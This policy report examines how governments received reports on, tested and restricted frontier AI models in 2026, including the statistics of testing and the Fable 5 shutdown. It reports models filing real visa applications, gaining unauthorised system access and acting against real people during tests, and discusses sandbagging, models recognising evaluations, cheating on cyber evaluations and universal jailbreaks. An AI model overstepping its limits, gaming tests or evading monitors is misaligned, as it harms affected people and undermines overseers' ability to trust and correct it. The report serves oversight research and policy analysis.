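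On 4 October Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The task force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority.

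The Force had a case within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but found the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. In May and August the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force responded by telling developers to report such behaviour and remedy it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action, but named no penalty.

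At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Michael is to design a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards body.

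The most precise part of the federal scheme is a set of voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the next day. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being told to and so defeats its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Incidents in which an outsider tricked the model into misbehaving fall into a different category. The agencies also want to hear about near misses. They ask companies to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, find the root cause of each incident and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

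Such a report can hurt the company that writes it. As Hoefer explains, an account of what failed and when the engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. In November the Force tried to address this by urging agencies to be more lenient, for at least 12 months, with companies that report in good faith. Accounts differ on which companies would benefit. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes relief for AI developers and calls it a reversal of the October warning. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a Washington think tank's newsletter, describes relief for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks. Overseers would learn different things in the two cases, because a victim can describe the attack but usually knows little about the model behind it.

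The United States has long made a similar trade in aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but not if it involved a crime or an accident. A rule for AI would need a limit like this, or a company could avoid responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

### What the European Union can compel

The European Union holds all three powers by statute. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model on the European market must normally keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model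 reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice supplies the details. Developers that sign it send the office a safety report on each model with systemic risk by the time they release the model. They also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

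If a developer's documents leave doubts, the AI Office can test the model itself, through its programming interface or with access to the source code, and can appoint outside experts to help. When an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can call for new safeguards or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses to provide information or access, or ignores one of these measures, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

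A developer can put a model on the market without the Commission's approval. An inquiry would normally start with documents and move to testing only if those fell short, so a full inquiry could easily outlast the model it concerned. The office's powers are also still new, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that dislikes the terms can withhold its model from Europe. The Commission would then have no authority over the model, even though people elsewhere could still use it, including to attack European targets.

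### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

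*Trust but Verify*, Ziosi's (2026) study for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims. So far, the law provides more for trust than for verification. It gives the state no right to run a model. Officials can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and the law protects employees who report dangers, but neither would reveal a risk the company had missed. Ziosi accepts that California still has to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

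The second concern is well founded because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Apart from events involving death, injury or catastrophe, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic's visa applications would probably not have qualified, although they look very much like a control incident under the voluntary federal practices. California can impose fines, but its definition is worse than the federal one.

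New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and dropped that ban, so the state can receive reports but sets no legal condition on release.

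Illinois has followed with SB 315, and Ziosi describes its framework and New York's as inspired by California's. State AI laws are vulnerable, however. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and Congress could override them by statute.

### What stays out of sight

Governments would miss a good deal even if every developer obeyed these laws and kept its promises. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January 2027, uses it for its own research until May and then starts to sell it, first to trusted partners and later to the public. By April, California would have received one or two summaries of the company's own assessment of the risk. The window in the June order would open about a month before the partners received the model. The European Commission might know from the company's notice that the model existed,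 but the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market and largely exclude purely internal use. The company would have used the model for about three months before any of these rules gave a government tester access to it.

Those months matter because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. The visa applications came from a model under test. Hoefer also describes a false tip that police in Philadelphia received in July from one of Anthropic's models. The company did not detect it until late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days starts when the developer discovers the incident, so even a strict one would have shortened only the time between Anthropic detecting the tip and the police hearing about it.

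Models also change after release. A developer can connect a model to new tools, loosen its safeguards or let it work longer on each task, and any of these can make it more dangerous without further training. California requires a new report for a substantially modified model, but the developer makes the initial decision about what counts as substantial. The European code calls for signatories to keep their safety reports up to date. The June order does not provide for a second review after release.

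Foreign developers have much less reason to cooperate with American or British testers. Europe's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, but a court cannot easily collect a fine from a firm with no European business. Open-weight models are in one way the easiest to examine, since an agency can download them without permission, but by then it is too late to stop the release. The agency can warn the public if it finds something alarming, but users can remove any safeguard that the developer adds later.

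### For and against voluntary access

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. The White House finalised its framework about two months after the president signed the order. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the duties for general-purpose models. The American government did not need the framework to start working with developers. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and on 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, as Forlini reported.

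Cooperation may also produce better tests. A developer that wants an evaluation to succeed can lend engineers, explain odd results and provide a version without safeguards. A developer forced to hand over its model has reason to let its lawyers decide what the testers get. Voluntary testing also burdens small companies less, since a firm with no dangerous model can decline to take part.

This access is weak because developers can end it whenever they want. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow or if the review is too short. These gaps are likely to appear when outside testing is most needed, because a company racing a rival to market has the most to lose by waiting 30 days and may also have done the least testing of its own. Neither the agreements nor the June order requires anyone to act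 on what the testers find.

American officials have tried to make up for the weakness with threats. Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The threats probably make refusal less likely, but they remove part of the voluntary approach's appeal. A developer that fears export controls will be as guarded as one under a legal duty, but it will have no statute defining its obligations and no settled way to appeal. Some members of Congress would rather require testing before release.

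On the evidence of 2026, voluntary access has been useful because it let government testers examine several of the most important American models sooner than a new law could have. But it is a poor permanent arrangement, because it works best with the developers that need oversight least. The table shows what each government could do in early December 2026.

| Government | Receive reports | Test a model | Stop or condition a release |
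|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Voluntary | Voluntary, for up to 30 days under the June order | No licensing power; export controls in some cases |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Voluntary | No power over frontier models as such |
| European Union | Yes, by law | Yes, by law | Yes, but developers need no approval before release |
| California (SB 53); similar framework in Illinois (SB 315) | Yes, by law | No | No; California can fine violations |
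| New York (RAISE Act) | Yes, from January 2027 | No | No; fines from January 2027 |

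## What testing can and cannot rule out

Even if a government held all three of these powers and gave its testers as much money, computing and access as they wanted, it could not remove the risk. The testers would find more dangers, and find them sooner, and more money would fix the errors that come from too little time or computing. But it would still be fundamentally difficult to predict from a model's behaviour in a laboratory what it will do when millions of strangers use it.

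### One test from start to finish

An evaluation might test whether a new model could help a small criminal group break into a hospital's computers. The testers start with a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and how. In this case, it might describe a few people with some hacking experience, a modest budget and one stolen password.

A threat model can leave out a real threat. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) warn in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that models learn so differently from people that they may find routes to harm that no tester has considered. For example, a language model that had also learned from genetic data might spot biological threats that humans miss. Anthropic's visa applications were a mild case, because before May 2026 probably nobody's threat model included an AI that filed real government forms by mistake.

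Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they build a substitute. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes one, a network of computers that resembles a target. The model has to find nine "flags", short pieces of text that mark its progress through an attack. A practice network can make an attack look too easy if it has no security staff watching for intruders, or too hard if it lacks the one forgotten, outdated machine that a real hospital might have.

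Test tasks also become too easy as models improve. In the 2025 results, models increasingly found the first flag but seldom the second or third. By spring 2026, AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. Once every new model passes a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is the most dangerous, and they have to build a harder one.

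The third step is elicitation, getting the model to perform as well as it can. Its performance depends on the instructions, the computing time and the scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools and divides up the work. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. With a better scaffold from other researchers, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first result alone would have led testers to underestimate the model.

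AISI saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when two weeks of work on a scaffold raised a leading model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13% as much text processing as the old one to reach a 25% success rate. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on a model's computing changed both its score and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. Money helps more with elicitation than with any other step. But testers eventually have to stop and write their report, while attackers can keep experimenting for as long as they can use the model.

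Even when a test only checks whether the model finds a flag, scoring can be difficult, because the model may find it through a flaw in the test without carrying out the attack. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol showed that how evaluators count such runs can affect the result more than anything else. Written answers are harder still to score. AISI uses AI models to grade laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that something essential is missing. It tried some of the instructions in a real laboratory to check the scale.

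Finally, testers have to infer the real-world risk from the scores. In one AISI study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have. This is a large effect, but an attacker with feasible instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon, and would have to avoid the police. Even with better access to the model, testers wouldn't know how many people are willing and able to do all that.

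### Why a clean result is weak evidence

If the model breaks into the practice hospital, the testers know it can. If it doesn't, the model may be incapable, or the testers may have given it the wrong tools, stopped too early or set an unrealistic task. In a paper written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound.

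A negative result cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but it can still be informative. Suppose that before a test, experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when it is absent. A positive result raises the probability from 20% to about 94%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 9%. If the test detected the ability 95% of the time, a negative result would lower the probability to just over 1%. The value of a negative result therefore depends heavily on the test's detection rate, which testers seldom know.

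One way to estimate how often a test detects a hidden ability is to make a model hide one and run the test. AISI has done this for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Models can sandbag when researchers tell them to. Detectors based on a model's internal activity worked well on small models. On a larger model with a more complicated task, both these detectors and those based on the model's written reasoning became less accurate. One likely reason is that sandbagging is hard to distinguish from honest mistakes, which are more common on harder tasks. The detection rate is therefore least certain for larger models and harder tasks, where it matters most.

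AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, by models that had not been told to do so. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. AISI acknowledges that its detector could have missed sandbagging that the models never put into words. In April 2026, it reported that an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out AISI's name despite its engineers' initial precautions.

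Car regulators faced this problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, whereas a model might learn to behave well in tests without anyone intending it, but overseers can use a similar remedy by monitoring what models do in real use. This works well for harms that start small but badly for those that are already disasters by the time anyone observes them.

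How much the limits of testing matter depends on who might do the harm. When the worry is misuse by people, testers only have to find more of a model's abilities than attackers can, rather than all of them. Testers may also have advantages, such as a version without safeguards or permission to retrain the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile government. Testers largely lose their advantage if somebody publishes or steals the model's parameters.

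Testing for risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, has to meet a higher standard. Testers would have to draw out the model's abilities as fully as the model itself could use them. They would also have to test earlier, because a misaligned model could cause harm while its developer was still training it or using it internally.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

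Testers can put a number on a clean record if their trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that n independent trials produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

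A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures if the model were used 10 million times. The true number might be zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the upper bound to one failure in 10 million uses, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure. Those trials would cost $300,000 if each were a short question costing one cent, or $1.5 billion if each were a long computer task costing $50.

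Many tests also contain fewer independent trials than they seem to. Testers might reach 3,000 trials by running 100 tasks 30 times each. If the model always fails on some kinds of task and never on others, the repetitions add almost no information, and the upper bound is closer to 3/100, or 3%. METR's results for GPT-5 followed roughly this pattern. For this reason, AISI bases its margins of error on the number of tasks, even though it usually runs each task ten times.

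Even 30 million trials would provide little evidence about how the model behaves with users who are unlike the testers. An attacker looks for the rare request that makes the model fail. If one request in a thousand succeeds and the attacker makes a thousand varied attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and would probably need fewer attempts.

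Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a real example of a search in the wrong place. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff discovered more tests with internet access and, in them, a fourth incident that a more careful search of the original records would not have found.

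Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but finding four incidents is a small test of a search method, especially when Anthropic already knew what they looked like. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four.

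### When safeguards fail together

Developers don't rely on testing alone. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use other models to monitor conversations, and ban users who seem malicious. Suppose there are three such layers, and each stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all the layers have in common, perhaps because the same company trained all of them on similar examples. Those attacks always get through, and the layers work independently against the other 95%. The total is

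0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

With the shared weakness, about fifty times as many attacks get through as the simple multiplication suggested. Improving each layer hardly helps, because even if every layer stopped 99% instead of 90%, 5.0% of attacks would still get through. Reducing the share of attacks that exploit the shared weakness from 5% to 1% would lower that total to about 1.1%. A tester who examines each layer separately could rate all three highly and miss most of the danger.

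The 5% could also rise quickly, because once someone publishes a method that defeats every layer, many other attackers will use it.

AISI's tests suggest that shared weaknesses are common. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. They found one for every system they had tested by December 2025. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

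Some safeguards have become much harder to defeat. AISI used requests related to biological misuse to test the safeguards on two models released six months apart. An expert defeated the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a public method, but needed more than seven hours and a new method for the second. A beginner would probably need far longer, so the improvement protects against many of the people who might try.

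The protection was very uneven, though. For one model, experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but 10 minutes for another type of harmful request. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

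The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a system is also becoming a less reliable measure of its safety. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a similar tool would need computing time more than expertise.

### What the tests did reveal

AISI's tests could not show that any model was safe, but they gave governments a clear account of how fast the danger was growing.

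| AISI's measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to a person with one to three years' experience | Under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% completed |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed |
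| Simplified tests of skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% passed (early 2023) | Over 60% passed |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one cyber task suited to an expert with ten or more years' experience. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and called this an upper bound on the doubling time. In May 2026 it reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

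Like most laboratory results, these figures may not carry over to real conditions. The copying tests, for instance, are simplified, and AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed at the real tasks. The figures may also be too low, because AISI often cannot retrain the models it tests, does not give them as much computing as they could use, and does not always build a special scaffold. More money and access would correct much of this.

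An agency that tests dangerous abilities has to let models use them, so a larger testing programme creates more chances for an accident. In summer 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine cyber test. By October AISI had tightened the security of its test environment, but it said that work remained.

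### Why METR trusted the conclusion more than the methods

When testers cannot rule out a danger directly, a developer can still use several kinds of evidence to argue that it is unlikely. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to be harmful, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave.

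Anthropic considers some of this evidence fairly weak, judging that the experiments and the examination of training each make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Combining the different kinds of evidence makes the case stronger only if they would not all fail for the same reason. But if models had learned to conceal their aims, both the behaviour tests and Anthropic's experience with earlier models would look good. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

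METR examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

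The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither.

The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more than their agreement. If a model is safe because its developer can control it, a more capable successor might be safe too, but if it is safe only because it can't yet do much damage, that reason will no longer hold once models become more capable.

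A developer can prepare for this by setting a warning threshold, a level of ability that should appear some time before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that such warnings will be reliable. A model may pass from the first level to the second between tests, or reach both at once.

People can also disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from AI that automates research. But METR also thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

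Better access would have improved these reviews, but, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are also no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model trustworthy or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on what accounts should contain. AI has no equivalent standards yet, and a bigger budget for auditors would not immediately create them.

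### When imperfect testing is good enough

No safety regulator removes all risk, and it would be odd to expect AI testers to do so. Drug trials, for example, miss rare side effects but are still considered useful.

Testing reduces risk even when it is incomplete, since a test that misses 40% of dangerous abilities still detects the other 60%. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), developers use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards, and AISI works with Britain's cyber security and defence science agencies on emerging threats. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat will discourage many people who would have spent ten minutes. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the leading models delay criminals from cheaply using new abilities, which gives everyone else time to prepare.

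This defence of testing is convincing when society can survive the failures and learn from them. If criminals use a model to break into one hospital, the harm may be serious, but the staff can restore their systems, the developer can block the method and other hospitals can repair the same flaw. The next attack of that kind should be harder. Drug regulation works similarly. Doctors report side effects that trials missed, and the regulator can change the label or withdraw the drug.

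Testing is much less reassuring when a single failure could kill millions of people or could not be undone. Suppose each new frontier model had a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, and testing cut that to 0.1%. Over 50 models, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from about 39% to about 5%. Few people would accept a 5% chance of an engineered pandemic, even though the reduction is excellent by ordinary standards, and there might be no opportunity to learn from the first one. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and a few thousand clean trials are least informative about rare disasters.

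Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a worrying test result as the latest point at which to act. They want developers to set limits well below the dangerous level of ability, because tests may understate what a model can do. A developer whose model reached a limit would stop until it could make a better argument for safety. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they propose that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development halt if they cannot do so.

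The first half of that proposal would demand little and would have made METR's reviews easier. The second half could stop most frontier development, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves believe that nobody understands AI systems well enough to guarantee their safety. Whether stopping is justified depends mainly on how likely one thinks an irreversible disaster is, which is what tests measure worst. Even a more modest limit would be hard to enforce. Barnett and Thiergart expect that when a model reaches one, its developer will face commercial and political pressure to find a quick fix, or to argue that the science of testing is too immature to justify stopping.

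## How test findings reached decisions in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model off the market for the first time. Testers at Amazon made the finding that prompted the decision, and it reached the cabinet in a telephone call from Amazon's chief executive. CAISI, the government's own testing centre, had apparently examined the same model. Its results seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose the ban and considerably more on the decision to lift it.

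### From announcement to shutdown

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company therefore offered it only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe how the list of recipients strained Anthropic's relations with the US government. The list began with 12 American companies. In the spring the administration approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request, according to a person close to Anthropic, but by early June the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

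President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing on 2 June. A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government and AISI among those who helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

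Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower one. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent that he worried about the hacking skills of every frontier model, including those of Anthropic's rivals. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. An order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

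According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with eight other models, and all of them, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who has advised the government on export controls, read Amazon's paper and took a similar view. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), she says the researchers worked only on publicly known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws themselves.

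One official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had released the model knowing that people could jailbreak it. Another source said the company at first refused to do anything, which a person close to Anthropic denied. Anthropic also maintains that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, which would mean officials banned it within days of approving it.

### The legal power and the people who used it

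Lutnick used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners. His order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly sent such letters about chip shipments to China. American rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting out Americans too. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recalls that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rang Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to come down, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

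The letter relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners, whatever their purpose.

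The department had also never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, did not count as an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department had none. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority.

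Lutnick signed the letter, but the US official said he acted at Trump's direction. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. It gives Lutnick a smaller role than Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) does. In both accounts, none of the main figures is responsible for testing models.

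The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the three departments had not formally reviewed this letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The lack of a formal review helps explain why only about a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the shutdown.

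### What CAISI's tests contributed

Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that someone had briefed Chris Fall, the centre's director, on the model's abilities. It concludes that these evaluations had little influence on what happened. Kessler, by contrast, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

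Both accounts could be partly right. CAISI may well have confirmed that the underlying model was extremely good at hacking, which nobody disputed. The urgent question on 12 June was whether Amazon's method gave the public access to that skill, and officials had about a day to find out. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but did not say whether the results came back before Lutnick sent the letter. In a statement that evening, Anthropic described the government's evidence as purely verbal.

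The tests had more influence on the negotiations that followed. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and Anthropic had to make more. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also rejects more harmless programming requests. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

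The testers could affect the outcome in this case because they had time, access and a narrow question to answer, but they did not decide it alone. Bessent and Wiles were pressing the Commerce Department to restore access, according to Transformer, and agency heads had to approve the changes.

Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, its opinion was hard to reconcile with the ban. But Anthropic's statement is the only public evidence of that opinion, because CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments.

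### The gentler treatment of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. A source said the reason was its "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

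OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In the company's own tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated the model below the company's highest level of cyber risk. The company also said it did not want this kind of government process to become permanent.

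CAISI then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the launch, and the public launch followed two days later. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was up to the company.

The official was right that OpenAI had received a request and that the law did not require a licence. But the request would have been difficult to refuse. It came less than two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's best products in one evening, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit models if they did not follow the June order's voluntary path.

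CAISI's role is clearer here than in the Anthropic case, because its tests came before the wide release and the government waited for them. But nobody has published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether they persuaded officials or only gave them a reason to stop waiting.

### Who controls the testers

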